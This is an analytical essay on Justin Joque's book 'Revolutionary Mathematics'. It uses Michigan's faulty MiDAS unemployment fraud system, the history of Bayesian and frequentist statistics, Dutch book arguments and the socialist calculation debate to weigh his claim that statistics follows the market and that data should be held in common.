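# Justin Joque's revolutionary mathematics and the idea of a socialist statistics

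## Michigan's faulty fraud detector and Joque's idea of objectification

*Revolutionary Mathematics*, published in 2022 by the left-wing publisher Verso, is a work of political theory by Justin Joque, a librarian and theorist at the University of Michigan. It covers statistics, including the statistics inside machine learning, which computers use to find patterns in data and make predictions. Joque argues that these calculations are now used to think and decide for people on the market's terms, and that society should remake them to serve ends other than profit. He calls that critique and remaking "revolutionary mathematics".

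Joque says the book began with a failure close to home. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to process benefit claims and catch fraud. The agency was short of money. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, notes that it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010 and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties.

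### What MiDAS did

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later described how the system worked. The software searched for discrepancies between the wages employers had paid and the benefits claimants had drawn. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, were found by default to have committed intentional fraud. So were those who ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they had indicated that the error was innocent. The program could not distinguish lies from mistakes. Claimants then received a bill for the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Those who neither appealed within 30 days nor paid could lose their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

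The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a partial review in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Associated Press, 2017). The full review found a lower rate. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed cases that the computer had decided alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Together, these make about 44,000 reversals in 62,784 cases, or 70%. By the agency's account, most of these claimants had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat.

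Joque told Lydia Nobbs, in an interview for the magazine *Public Seminar*, that MiDAS had thrown 34,000 people off their benefits. His figure probably comes from the reversals in computer-only cases, since 85% of 40,195 is about 34,170. If so, it counts cases rather than people, and it leaves out nearly 10,000 reversals in cases that an investigator had worked on. The State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) gives a better count of people, reporting that nearly 40,000 residents had received refunds totaling more than $20.8 million.

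He also said that the accused had no way to appeal. They could appeal within 30 days, but many heard of the finding only after that deadline had passed. Judges sided with the agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). One claimant, Grant Bauserman, protested in time after the agency billed him for $19,910, but it still took his tax refund. Three months later, the agency declared its own finding void and returned the money.

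The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Staff had warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. In November 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor concluded that the practice broke federal rules. Michigan's legislature has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

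Compensation took much longer. Bauserman's suit reached the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,000 people shared the money. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that the group was so small because it included only people who had lost money without a chance to be heard. In the separate federal suit, an appeals court granted two agency supervisors immunity in 2023. The agency replaced its computer system in November 2026. Briscoe's *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) reports that the new system automates routine steps so that staff can focus on complicated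 claims.

### Objectification

Joque is the university's visualization librarian, and his first book, *Deconstruction Machines*, was about cyberwar and the philosophy of Jacques Derrida. *Revolutionary Mathematics* grew out of a 2018 project with John Cheney-Lippold, a scholar of digital culture at the same university. *Infidel Mathematics*, their outline, proposed that statistics "think and work for us" much as commodities do in Karl Marx's *Capital*. MiDAS gave Joque a concrete example of the problem. Knowing that the algorithm was wrong does not help a person who has lost her benefits and cannot buy food. Joque wanted to know where such a system gets its power.

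His answer is objectification, in a sense he takes from Marx. People hand the management of their affairs to objects, and decisions that people made then look like facts. This differs from the everyday sense of treating a person as a thing. In *Revolutionary Mathematics*, a video interview with Baroncelli that shares the book's title, Joque explained the idea through the price of coffee. The price reduces countless dealings over labour, rent and goods to one number, say three dollars. A customer who thinks the coffee is worth $1.50 cannot bargain, so she pays the three dollars or goes without. Although no chemist could find the three dollars in the coffee, she comes to feel that they are somehow in it.

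A credit score works the same way, except that people also change their behavior because of it. The number is an invention, but lenders act on it, so a low score shuts a person out of a mortgage or a car loan, and people take out credit cards to raise it. *Meet the New Math, Same as the Old Math*, Taylor Hines's review of the book in Damage, quotes Joque as saying that credit reports matter mainly for their power to limit access to capital, rather than for their accuracy. Some MiDAS victims dealt with both systems at once. Patti Jo Cahoo, a plaintiff in the federal suit, discovered the full size of her alleged debt on her credit report, and Carr writes that many of the accused were still failing credit checks in 2024.

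In Joque's third example, an airline cancels a flight, and a desk agent who would like to help tells the passenger that the computer won't allow a change. The agent may fully agree with the passenger's case, but "even the most persuasive of critiques will not book a different flight." Somebody at the airline once decided which changes staff could make. At the desk, that decision has become a property of the machine, and whoever made it isn't there to argue with.

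The court record shows the same thing happening inside the Michigan agency. The agency wrote the rules for finding fraud, and a contractor coded them. A consulting firm had advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, but also to have an examiner review the system's recommendations. The agency automated the findings without requiring that review. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy unit, testified that he had argued against the fraud rules and that nobody listened. The agency also had money at stake. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016. Claimants saw only a notice stating that they had committed fraud.

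MiDAS is limited as evidence for the wider argument, though. Its fraud findings came from fixed if-then rules that did not estimate the probability of fraud, and the court remarked that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its owner was also a state agency, which had a motive to raise revenue but no competitors. The case therefore supports what Joque says about the power of computed verdicts, but we can learn little from it about statistics or the market.

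Joque thinks objectification can also do good. It spares people from having to remember and renegotiate everything, and nobody would want to bargain over every cup of coffee. This is part of his disagreement with Georg Lukács, the Hungarian Marxist who made "reification" a central term of left-wing theory in the 1920s. For Lukács, reification occurs when a relation between people takes on the character of a thing, and the harm lies in what this hides. Joque calls him "half right". He agrees that something is hidden, but he thinks it is the fact that objects have taken over thinking that people used to do. Revealing the truth would go a long way towards solving the problem if concealment were the main one, but a machine that has been handed a decision can go on making it after everyone has learned how it works.

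### Why correction and exposure fall short

The same reasoning explains why Joque keeps his distance from the literature on algorithmic bias, though he admires it. Writers such as Safiya Noble and Virginia Eubanks have shown algorithms repeating older patterns of discrimination. Joque worries that readers will conclude that the algorithm is what needs fixing. Employers, landlords and lenders sorted people unfairly long before they had software, and a system built only to predict will learn from that history and repeat it. In the extract in Verso Books' *Technology has been turned against humanity's very survival* (2022), he adds that such systems are harder to resist because they present their outputs as "objective facts". Even if a lender removes every error from its scoring model, the model may still accurately rate one group as a worse risk because past exclusion has left that group with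 less wealth.

Joque regards MiDAS as simply broken rather than biased. A version that falsely accused every race and sex at the same rate would have passed a common test of fairness and ruined just as many people. Still, Michigan removed one injustice by changing the procedure. Staff now had to investigate and contact the claimant before finding fraud, which ended default verdicts at midnight. Joque can fairly reply that unemployed people remained as dependent on the agency as before. That is a reason to do more than correct the system, but the correction was still valuable.

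A more ambitious remedy, dereification, would free people from such objects by exposing the social relations behind them. Joque told Nobbs that this is the standard aim on the left and that he does not share it. A mortgage applicant may understand that a credit score is a social convention, but the bank will still ask for it. Joque also denies that there is any bare reality to return to. He told Baroncelli that we encounter even soil as land, or as something potentially productive, and that a society without capitalism would still need abstractions to organise labour and move goods. He considers exposing these social relations useful only insofar as it helps people build fairer objectifications.

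Joque sometimes puts this too strongly. He told Nobbs about systems that "no amount of belief or critique can unsettle", but critics did unsettle MiDAS, his own leading example. Staff complained, and the director had the automatic findings switched off. More than a year later a congressman called for a review of every case, and the agency eventually reversed about 44,000 findings. This was possible because MiDAS had an owner who could turn it off, and courts could make that owner pay. Nobody has that kind of control over the price of coffee, and a credit score is more like the price of coffee than like MiDAS, because so many separate lenders rely on it. The case against dereification is therefore strongest where no single party controls an abstraction.

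Hines agrees with Joque that showing what these systems are "really doing" will not disarm them, but accuses him of forgetting this. Joque spends much of the book on the mathematics beneath the systems, as though understanding it deeply enough might disarm them after all. Joque would reply that he studies the foundations in order to build on them differently, though whether that is enough depends on what he thinks the foundations are.

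### Mysteries

Joque uses the word "mysteries" for abstractions, such as value or probability, that work in practice without a fully rational foundation. He models the idea on an eighteenth-century dispute about calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz had developed to compute slopes, areas and rates of change. In 1734 the Irish philosopher and bishop George Berkeley attacked its logic in *The Analyst*, which he addressed to "an infidel mathematician". Berkeley complained that freethinkers mocked the mysteries of religion while accepting worse ones in their own science.

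The slope of the curve y = x² shows what he meant. If x increases by a small amount, o, the height of the curve rises from x² to (x + o)², an increase of 2xo + o². Dividing that by o gives the steepness over the small step, 2x + o. The mathematician then discards the remaining o and declares that the slope is 2x. But dividing by o is legitimate only if o is not zero, and discarding it only if o is zero. Berkeley was right that the argument, as it stood, contradicted itself, although it gave the correct slope (6 at x = 3, for example).

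Mathematicians kept using calculus anyway. It gained secure foundations only in the nineteenth century, when Augustin-Louis Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass defined the slope as a limit, the number that 2x + o gets as close to as we like when o is small enough, without o having to equal zero. Joque concludes that a sound critique left calculus as powerful as before, and that people who hope to replace value or probability should act like the infidel mathematician and propose new mysteries that work.

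Joque's comparison with calculus has two weaknesses. Calculus eventually got a rational foundation, so its history doesn't give us reason to think that a mystery must stay one. It also worked in a different sense. Calculus worked because its answers were correct, whatever Berkeley or anyone else believed about them, while a credit score works because banks act on it. MiDAS worked in this second sense for almost two years, even though most of its fraud findings were wrong. People have to enforce an abstraction of this kind, and they can stop enforcing it.

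It is harder to say what a probability refers to, and statisticians have long disagreed about it. A forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, and the next day it either rains or stays dry. Joque says that nothing in the sky corresponds to the 70%, yet forecasts are plainly useful, and some forecasters are better than others. Of the statisticians' answers, Joque ties the Bayesian one, that a probability measures a degree of belief, most closely to the market.

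## Betting odds and the claim that statistics follows the market

The frequentist answer, the main rival to the Bayesian one, treats probability as the share of times an outcome occurs over a long run of trials. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads because about half of many thousands of flips land heads, and a single flip has no probability of its own. Frequentists call this measure objective, but Joque told Baroncelli that it still depends on choosing a reference class, the set of cases that count as repeats of the same trial. A forecaster who wants the frequency of rain can count all days, all December days, or only December days with today's air pressure, and each choice may give a different number.

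In Joque's history, as statisticians moved from this view toward the Bayesian one, their subject came to look more like economics.

### From evidence to costs

Ronald Fisher, the British statistician whose methods are still taught in introductory courses, designed experiments to measure evidence against chance. In his best-known example, a woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea was poured into a cup first. Fisher gives her eight cups, four of each kind, and asks her to pick out the four with milk first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a guesser would get them all right one time in 70, or 1.4% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if only luck is involved, and a small p-value is evidence against luck but doesn't rule it out.

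Joque slightly misdescribed this when he told Nobbs that Fisher's method gives "the likelihood that the conclusion is due to chance". The 1.4% is the chance of a perfect score if she is guessing. Fisher's calculation cannot give the chance that she was guessing, given her perfect score.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who challenged Fisher from the late 1920s, distinguished two kinds of mistake, raising a false alarm and missing a real effect, and asked what each would cost. Joque illustrates their approach with a steel mill that is 99% sure its steel is as good as promised and enters the other 1% in its accounts as an expected loss. Strictly, the 99% describes how the mill's inspections perform over many batches. Schneiß (2024) points out in *Über die mathematischen Grundlagen des Informationskapitalismus*, a German review of Joque's book, that Neyman and Pearson were still frequentists.

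Fisher hated this approach, and the three men attacked each other in print for decades. The statistician George Box noted in *Quality Improvement* that the two errors closely matched the "producer's and consumer's risks" of factory inspection, which are rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. In 1955 Fisher objected that rules for inspecting goods could not be the basis of a theory of scientific inference. His objection is good evidence for Joque, because a hostile contemporary had noticed the same connection with industry. But a publicly owned mill would also need to know how often its beams fail and what a failure costs.

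The last step was to treat probability as a person's degree of belief. Joque mainly follows the version developed by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. De Finetti began his treatise with "Probability does not exist". *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains that he meant it does not exist outside people's judgments. Joque credits Savage with seeing that statisticians thought they were establishing truth but were working out which opinions are worth something. Joque concludes that statistics is "a subdiscipline of economy".

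*Making Statistics Work* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, describes an effort in the 1950s to unite probability theory with economics. Savage and the economists Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow were among those involved, and some hoped to connect subjective probability with the local information in markets. The post calls the attempt premature and treats Bayesian inference today as one useful part of a larger toolkit.

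### How Bayes' theorem changes a belief

The rule for revising beliefs comes from Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay appeared in 1763, after his death. (Joque placed him in the nineteenth century when he spoke to Baroncelli, but his book has the right century.) For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem is:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and P(H given E) is the posterior. In the tea experiment, suppose we start with a 1% chance that the woman has a perfect palate and a 99% chance that she is guessing. After eight correct cups, the probability that she has the palate rises to about 41%. If we had started at 50%, it would have risen to almost 99%. Fisher's calculation leaves out this step, and its result depends heavily on the prior.

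Joque's example is a website estimating a 2% chance that a visitor will click on an advertisement. Suppose the company uses a Beta(2,98) distribution as its prior, a curve that spreads belief over every possible click rate. This is as if the company had already seen 2 clicks and 98 non-clicks, so the average is 2/100, or 2%. The company then shows the advertisement 10 times and gets 2 clicks. Adding these 2 clicks and 8 non-clicks to the earlier counts gives Beta(4,106), with an average of 4/110, or about 3.6%.

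The raw frequency in those 10 showings was 20%, so the prior kept the company from overreacting to a lucky start. The prior matters less as data build up. If the company had instead recorded 200 clicks in 1,000 showings, the same 20% frequency, the estimate would have risen to 18.4%. This is what Joque means when he says that a subjective probability should become more objective with more data.

Joque also argues that Bayesian methods suit automation better, because a frequentist cannot assign a probability to one visitor's click. That is true under the strict frequentist definition of probability, but a frequentist company can still estimate the click rate among similar visitors, update it after every showing and use it to price the advertisement. Joque's claim that businesses saw commercial value in Bayesian methods is stronger. Schneiß repeats an anecdote from the book in which Michael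 Lynch, a software entrepreneur, described Bayesian statistics to *Wired* in 2000 as the "key to a secret garden".

### The Dutch book

If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and the day stays dry, nobody can say she was wrong, because she also allowed a 40% chance of no rain. Joque asks why, then, anyone's degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability. According to him, Bayes saw the regularity of chance as evidence of God. Modern writers often appeal instead to the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

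Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If she also thinks there is a 70% chance of no rain, she will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the day is dry. A bookmaker can then sell her both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one of them will pay out, so she loses 30 cents whatever the weather. If her two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker could guarantee her a loss by buying the tickets from her instead. She avoids a sure loss only if they add up to exactly 100%.

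Similar bets yield the other basic rules of probability. The mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved in 1955 that, conversely, no such set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone whose probabilities obey the rules. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) still takes this approach. It defines the probability of an event as the price at which a gambler would buy or sell a $1 ticket on it, and derives the rules from that definition.

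Joque infers that probability and statistics are "founded on this idea of the market". The argument uses prices and contracts, but a wager between two people is much less than a market, since it requires no companies, competition or private ownership of industry.

Real trading fits the Dutch book argument badly, because the argument assumes that a person will buy and sell a ticket at the same price, whereas dealers buy low and sell high. Suppose a dealer pays 50 cents for a rain ticket and sells it for 70, and pays 30 cents for a no-rain ticket and sells it for 50. Nobody can guarantee a profit by trading with him, yet his prices imply only that the probability of rain is between 50% and 70%. *Possibilistic inferential models* describes how the theorems extend to such cases, where they support bounds on a probability instead of an exact number.

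The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises further problems. Anyone can refuse to bet, and a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus might rationally accept either of two $2 wagers but not both. The encyclopedia therefore favors a reading it traces to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, in which the bookmaker is a way to expose a contradiction in how someone values the same options.

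Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the test this way in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 AI models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. In one case a model put 40% on a modest fall, 38.33% on a modest rise and 81.67% on one or the other, although the last figure should have been 78.33%. Nobody could trade on these answers, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the "profit" purely as a measure of inconsistency. They also stress that consistency is different from accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

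### Deriving probability without bets

The rules of probability can also be derived without betting, which weakens Joque's inference. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, the physicist Richard Cox (1961) recalls that his 1946 article derived them from Boolean algebra, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He assumed, for example, that the plausibility of a statement should determine the plausibility of its denial. From a few such assumptions, he argued that any sensible scale of plausibility can be converted into ordinary probability.

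Cox's proof has a gap. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* that the result fails when there are only finitely many possibilities. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, he lists extra assumptions that repair it but finds them strong and arguably unnatural. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) reaches a result similar to Cox's from four different requirements, also without relying on bets.

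The philosopher James Joyce, who teaches at Joque's university, argues in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce 1998) that the Dutch book is the wrong kind of reason for a rule about belief because it is practical. His alternative starts from accuracy and can be applied to the same forecast of 60% for rain and 70% for no rain. The error of each number is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what does not. If it rains, the total error is 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65. If it stays dry, the total is 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45. Lowering both numbers by 15 points, to 45% and 55%, makes them add up to 100%. The error then falls to 0.605 if it rains and 0.405 if it stays dry, so the revised forecast is more accurate in either case.

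Joyce proved that a better forecast of this kind always exists for beliefs that break the rules, provided the measure of error meets certain conditions. Joque could reply that an error score is still a kind of cost, and critics can dispute Joyce's conditions as they dispute Cox's. But neither Joyce's argument nor Cox's involves buying or selling. The Dutch book argument shows that economic language can express the rules of probability, but it doesn't show that the rules depend on a market.

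Joque also told Nobbs that "hyper-rationalists" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, had embraced Bayesian statistics as the height of rationality, sometimes in "obscene and problematic ways". Views on the forum varied, however. In *Dutch Books and Decision Theory*, one contributor wrote that it was "far from clear" whether the betting arguments prove what they are meant to.

### Where the purpose enters

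To choose an action, a decision-maker needs a loss function as well as a probability. The loss function states how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) gives the standard advice, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The British statistician David Cox (1978) likewise listed the prior, the possible decisions and the utility, or value, of their results as separate ingredients of a Bayesian analysis.

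An invented example shows what difference this makes. Suppose that a benefits agency, unlike the one that ran MiDAS, estimates the probability p that a claimant has committed fraud. Stopping an honest person's benefit has a cost of C_wrong, and paying a fraudster has a cost of C_miss. The expected loss from stopping the benefit is (1 − p) × C_wrong, and from paying it, p × C_miss. The agency does better by stopping the benefit when

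p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

An agency that cares mostly about its budget might set C_wrong at 1 and C_miss at 4, which gives a threshold of 0.2. An agency that cares mostly about hardship might set them at 9 and 1, which gives a threshold of 0.9. If a claimant's probability of fraud is 0.3, the first agency stops her benefit and the second pays her, although both have the same data, prior and posterior.

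The example supports Joque's claim that a statistical system that makes decisions has somebody's priorities built into it. In a company, those priorities usually include profit. Joque says YouTube's engineers did not set out to promote neo-Nazi videos, but the system they built learned that more extreme material kept people watching. Changing the loss function could change such results without changing Bayes' theorem, which counts against the idea that the theorem itself is tied to the market.

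Joque still has a good reply. Before anyone can calculate a probability, somebody has to decide what counts as fraud and which data to collect. The agency must also weigh a missed rent payment against a lost public dollar. Only the ratio between the two harms affects the threshold, so the agency need not measure them in money, but it does have to compare them. Joque told Baroncelli that he sees statistical tools as neither neutral nor fixed in their effects, because they "smuggle" in certain ways of understanding the world. Here the tool brings in the idea that one harm can be traded against another, an assumption a socialist agency would also have to make.

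### How large was the Bayesian revolution?

The harshest criticism of Joque's history comes from Abby Cartus (2024), a working statistician. She wrote *Lies, damn lies, statistics, and Verso books*, a review in her newsletter, Closed Form, after reading three of the book's eight chapters. She could not follow its argument and suspected that it was heading toward "Bayesian statistics = capitalism = bad", but her historical objections do not depend on whether she was right about that.

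Cartus argues that Joque has the order backward. Reasoning from effects to probable causes was the central problem of probability long before Fisher, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved it independently of Bayes. In that longer history, Fisher's frequentism looks like an interruption. Dupré, in *The Cox Theorem*, lists Augustus De Morgan, Henri Poincaré and Émile Borel among the distinguished mathematicians who accepted Laplace's approach, which supports her argument. The return to Bayes is also incomplete. Frequentist methods are still the norm in clinical research, where Cartus works, and she adds that Bayesians often take their priors from published frequencies.

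Schneiß agrees that Joque exaggerates the break, though he notes that Joque is writing about a breakthrough in the use of Bayesian methods rather than their invention. This answers the complaint about dates but makes it harder to credit the theory for the change. The blog post on *Making Statistics Work* lists general-purpose Bayesian computing among the things missing in the 1950s, and the old theory became widely useful partly because people had built machines that could apply it.

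Cartus's most damaging objection concerns Joque's account of Fisher. Joque writes that Fisher modeled a statistics for an "agrarian society", Neyman and Pearson one for an industrial society, and Bayes, through his modern interpreters, one for the information age. But Fisher developed many of his methods at Rothamsted, an English research station he joined in 1919. John Bennet Lawes, an industrialist who had patented an artificial fertilizer, founded the station in 1843. Fisher's field trials there compared the effects of chemical fertilizers on crop yields, and he corresponded with William Gosset, the head brewer at Guinness, who was working on similar problems. This was industrial research conducted on farms. Joque's sequence of three economies, each with its own statistics, therefore does not hold, but Fisher's industrial ties strengthen his broader point that commercial needs shaped the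 field.

Cartus also thinks Joque misidentifies the source of machine learning's power. She attributes it to huge quantities of data and computing, which companies obtain through surveillance and heavy use of energy, and considers these a better subject for political economy than the philosophy of Bayes. Schneiß attributes the AI boom of the 2010s partly to new statistical and learning methods, but also to the internet's growing stores of data, cheaper computing and the wider move to digital technology.

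Joque had anticipated some of this. In a footnote to their 2018 outline, he and Cheney-Lippold acknowledged that machine learning techniques are often not wholly Bayesian, but called Bayesianism a "spark" for a broader change in how people extract meaning from data. The claim has some support, since most machine learning uses techniques that keep a small sample from swaying a model too much, much as the prior did in the advertising example. But such an influence is hard to test, and a system can descend from Bayesian methods without working in a Bayesian way. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models on problems with a known correct posterior. The models broke Bayes' rule without a reasoning mode, but came close to the right answer on the simpler problems when they had one.

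Joque rejects the equation that Cartus feared. He told Baroncelli that he was not describing "bad bourgeois statistics" that socialists should replace. He thinks the Bayesians made an important discovery, because they exposed the connection between knowledge and political economy.

Mazliak (2016), in *The beginnings of the Soviet encyclopedia*, describes how Soviet officials distrusted economic models that left room for chance, which they associated with markets and private speculation. In the late 1920s, party organizations wanted production figures that suited the plan, and they prevailed over statisticians who defended their own methods. A campaign against "bourgeois specialists" began at the end of 1928 and soon reached the mathematicians. Even so, probability flourished in Moscow, where Andrei Kolmogorov developed the axioms he published in 1933, which are now standard and do not refer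 to bets or prices. Joque also links probability to markets, but he does not want to purge the mathematics. He told Nobbs that the political economy in which people use it needs to change, including who owns the data.

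## Closed data sets and the case for common use

Joque argues for changing who owns data by turning an old objection to socialism against capitalism. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises raised the objection in 1920, and *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) traces the century of debate that followed.

Mises imagined a government that owned every factory, mine and field. Nobody would buy or sell these things, so they would have no prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one could count tons and working hours, but would have no common unit for comparing them. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. In his example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why.

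In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error, for instance by raising the price of anything that ran short. Large data sets have since revived the idea that something could replace market prices, and not only among socialists. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book's prediction that data will replace prices as the economy's chief organizing principle. Mises's followers still disagree. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* restates their view that the difficulty lies in what a planner can know, not in a lack of computing power, since people reveal much of what matters only when they trade.

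### Joque's reversal

Joque describes a matching failure under capitalism, the "capitalist calculation problem". As Schneiß reconstructs the argument, machine learning is most productive with broad data sets that are open to many users, but a company gains an edge only from data its rivals lack. The more profitable a data set or model is, the more reason its owner has to restrict access to it or even falsify it. Competition therefore holds back tools essential to informational capitalism, an economy that profits from data and the knowledge computed from them.

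In *Is There an Alternative to Algorithmic Capitalism?*, Muldoon (2022) links this to the enclosure of common land, a comparison Joque takes from the geographer David Harvey. Intellectual property law and the ownership of platforms turn ideas that once belonged to everyone into private assets. Joque told Nobbs that states used to pay for much of the data produced, for example through censuses, but decisions now increasingly rely on information held by companies such as Amazon and Facebook. He calls this the enclosure of the "general intellect", Marx's term for a society's shared knowledge.

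The reversal is less exact than the name suggests. Mises thought the numbers a planner needed would not exist without markets, while Joque thinks useful numbers exist but their owners hide them. An economy could have both problems, so Joque's argument doesn't answer Mises even if it is right.

### What four firms gain by sharing

An invented example shows what is at stake. Four manufacturers each hold 2,500 service records for the same type of pump, and 2% of the pumps develop a fault. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate, is:

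√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the fault rate and n the number of records. For one firm, the error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,500) = 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points. If the firms pool their 10,000 records, it falls to 0.14 points. A single firm that found a 2% fault rate could say with about 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 1.45% and 2.55%. Together, the firms could narrow that range to 1.73–2.27%.

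Each firm may still refuse to publish its records. Suppose there are four firms, and each firm's records are worth $20,000 to each of its three rivals. Publishing them costs the firm $30,000 because the rivals use them to win its customers. If all four publish, each gains $60,000 from the others' records and loses $30,000, for a net gain of $30,000. But a firm that withholds its records avoids the $30,000 loss whatever the others do, so all four withhold and none gains anything.

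A simple rule that only firms contributing records may use the pool would fix this version of the problem. Under a similar arrangement, competing lenders already send repayment records to credit bureaus and draw on one another's records in return. Credit scores are calculated from these records. So competition doesn't always prevent pooling, although credit bureaus also show that a pool can benefit its members rather than the people whose records it holds.

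The rule works less well when one firm is dominant. A company with 9,000 of the 10,000 records already has a standard error of 0.15 points, and joining would lower it only to 0.14. A rival with 333 records would cut its error from 0.77 points to 0.14. The dominant company would lose its lead and gain almost no accuracy. The large platforms that worry Joque are in this position.

Pooling also creates an opportunity to cheat. If one of the four equal firms reports none of the 50 faults it found, the pooled rate drops from 2% to 1.5%. The calculated standard error also drops, to 0.12 percentage points, so the wrong answer looks more precise than the right one. Joque told Nobbs that enclosed data sets make fakes more profitable, and he connects this with disinformation and scientific findings that other researchers cannot reproduce.

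### Greyball and Volkswagen

According to Muldoon, Joque writes that corporations now fabricate their economic conditions on a scale once thought the "exclusive preserve of Soviet bureaucracy". His examples include Greyball, a program Uber used to avoid inspectors, and Volkswagen's emissions software.

*The New York Times* revealed Uber's Greyball program on March 3, 2017. According to Fortune's (2017) summary of the story, Uber identified officials in a new city by watching how they used its app, checking their credit cards for links to the police, and marking off the area around government offices. It then showed them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" that never arrived.

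Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. On December 5, a city employee booked four rides from a concert hall within half an hour, and the drivers cancelled all four. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) records Uber's admission that it tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to officials, and blocked 29 ride requests over two weeks. The bureau also surveyed regulators elsewhere. Of the 17 agencies that replied, seven suspected such tactics and four said they had evidence.

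The bureau compared two kinds of inspection to find out whether the deception had continued. In the city, officers hailed cars through the app, which could have identified them. At the airport, they walked up to waiting drivers, so the software could not interfere. Drivers failed at similar rates in both places, and the bureau found no sign of Greyball after April 2015, though it cautioned that this was not proof. Uber promised on March 8, 2017, to stop using the tool against officials, and federal prosecutors opened an inquiry. Portland decided not to penalize the company, according to Engadget's *Portland finds Uber used 'Greyball' to evade 16 authorities* (2017).

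Volkswagen's deception was much larger. The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in about 590,000 diesel vehicles detected emissions tests. It switched the full pollution controls on for the test and weakened them in normal driving, when some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, found that emissions on the road did not match those in the laboratory. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits their work with prompting the official investigation. Volkswagen denied using such a device before admitting it in September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.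 The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the scandal's total cost at about $21 billion.

Both cases show companies producing false data for profit. But the companies were deceiving regulators, not rivals, and neither case involved a refusal to pool data that would have been useful to an industry. Joque's Soviet comparison also weakens his argument, because Soviet officials falsified figures without private owners or competing firms. Common ownership would not by itself remove the motive, since anyone whose income or position depends on a number has a reason to falsify it.

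Independent measurement did help in both cases. The West Virginia researchers could test cars on the road, and Portland's officers could inspect drivers without using Uber's app. The bureau later recommended collecting data from the companies in real time and pressing for open access to it. That would address part of the problem Joque raises while leaving Uber privately owned.

### The case for common use, and its risks

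Joque wants to go further. In *On Revolutionary Mathematics*, Beer quotes him as saying that only "communal, socialised usage" can turn data into meaningful and productive knowledge. Beer considers the gap between this and present conditions insurmountable. He also suspects that people subject to an automated, data-driven system would experience it much like any other, whatever values its owners professed.

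Privacy makes pooling harder but doesn't always rule it out. The four pump makers need to share only their totals, and they can hide even those from one another. The first firm adds a secret random number, say 7,312, to its 50 faults and passes 7,362 to the second, which adds its own 50 and passes the sum on. When the first firm gets back 7,512, it subtracts 7,312 and announces the total of 200. No firm learns another's count unless two of them share the figures they saw. The method can't stop a firm from lying about its count, and it doesn't help when the useful information is in the individual records, as with medical notes.

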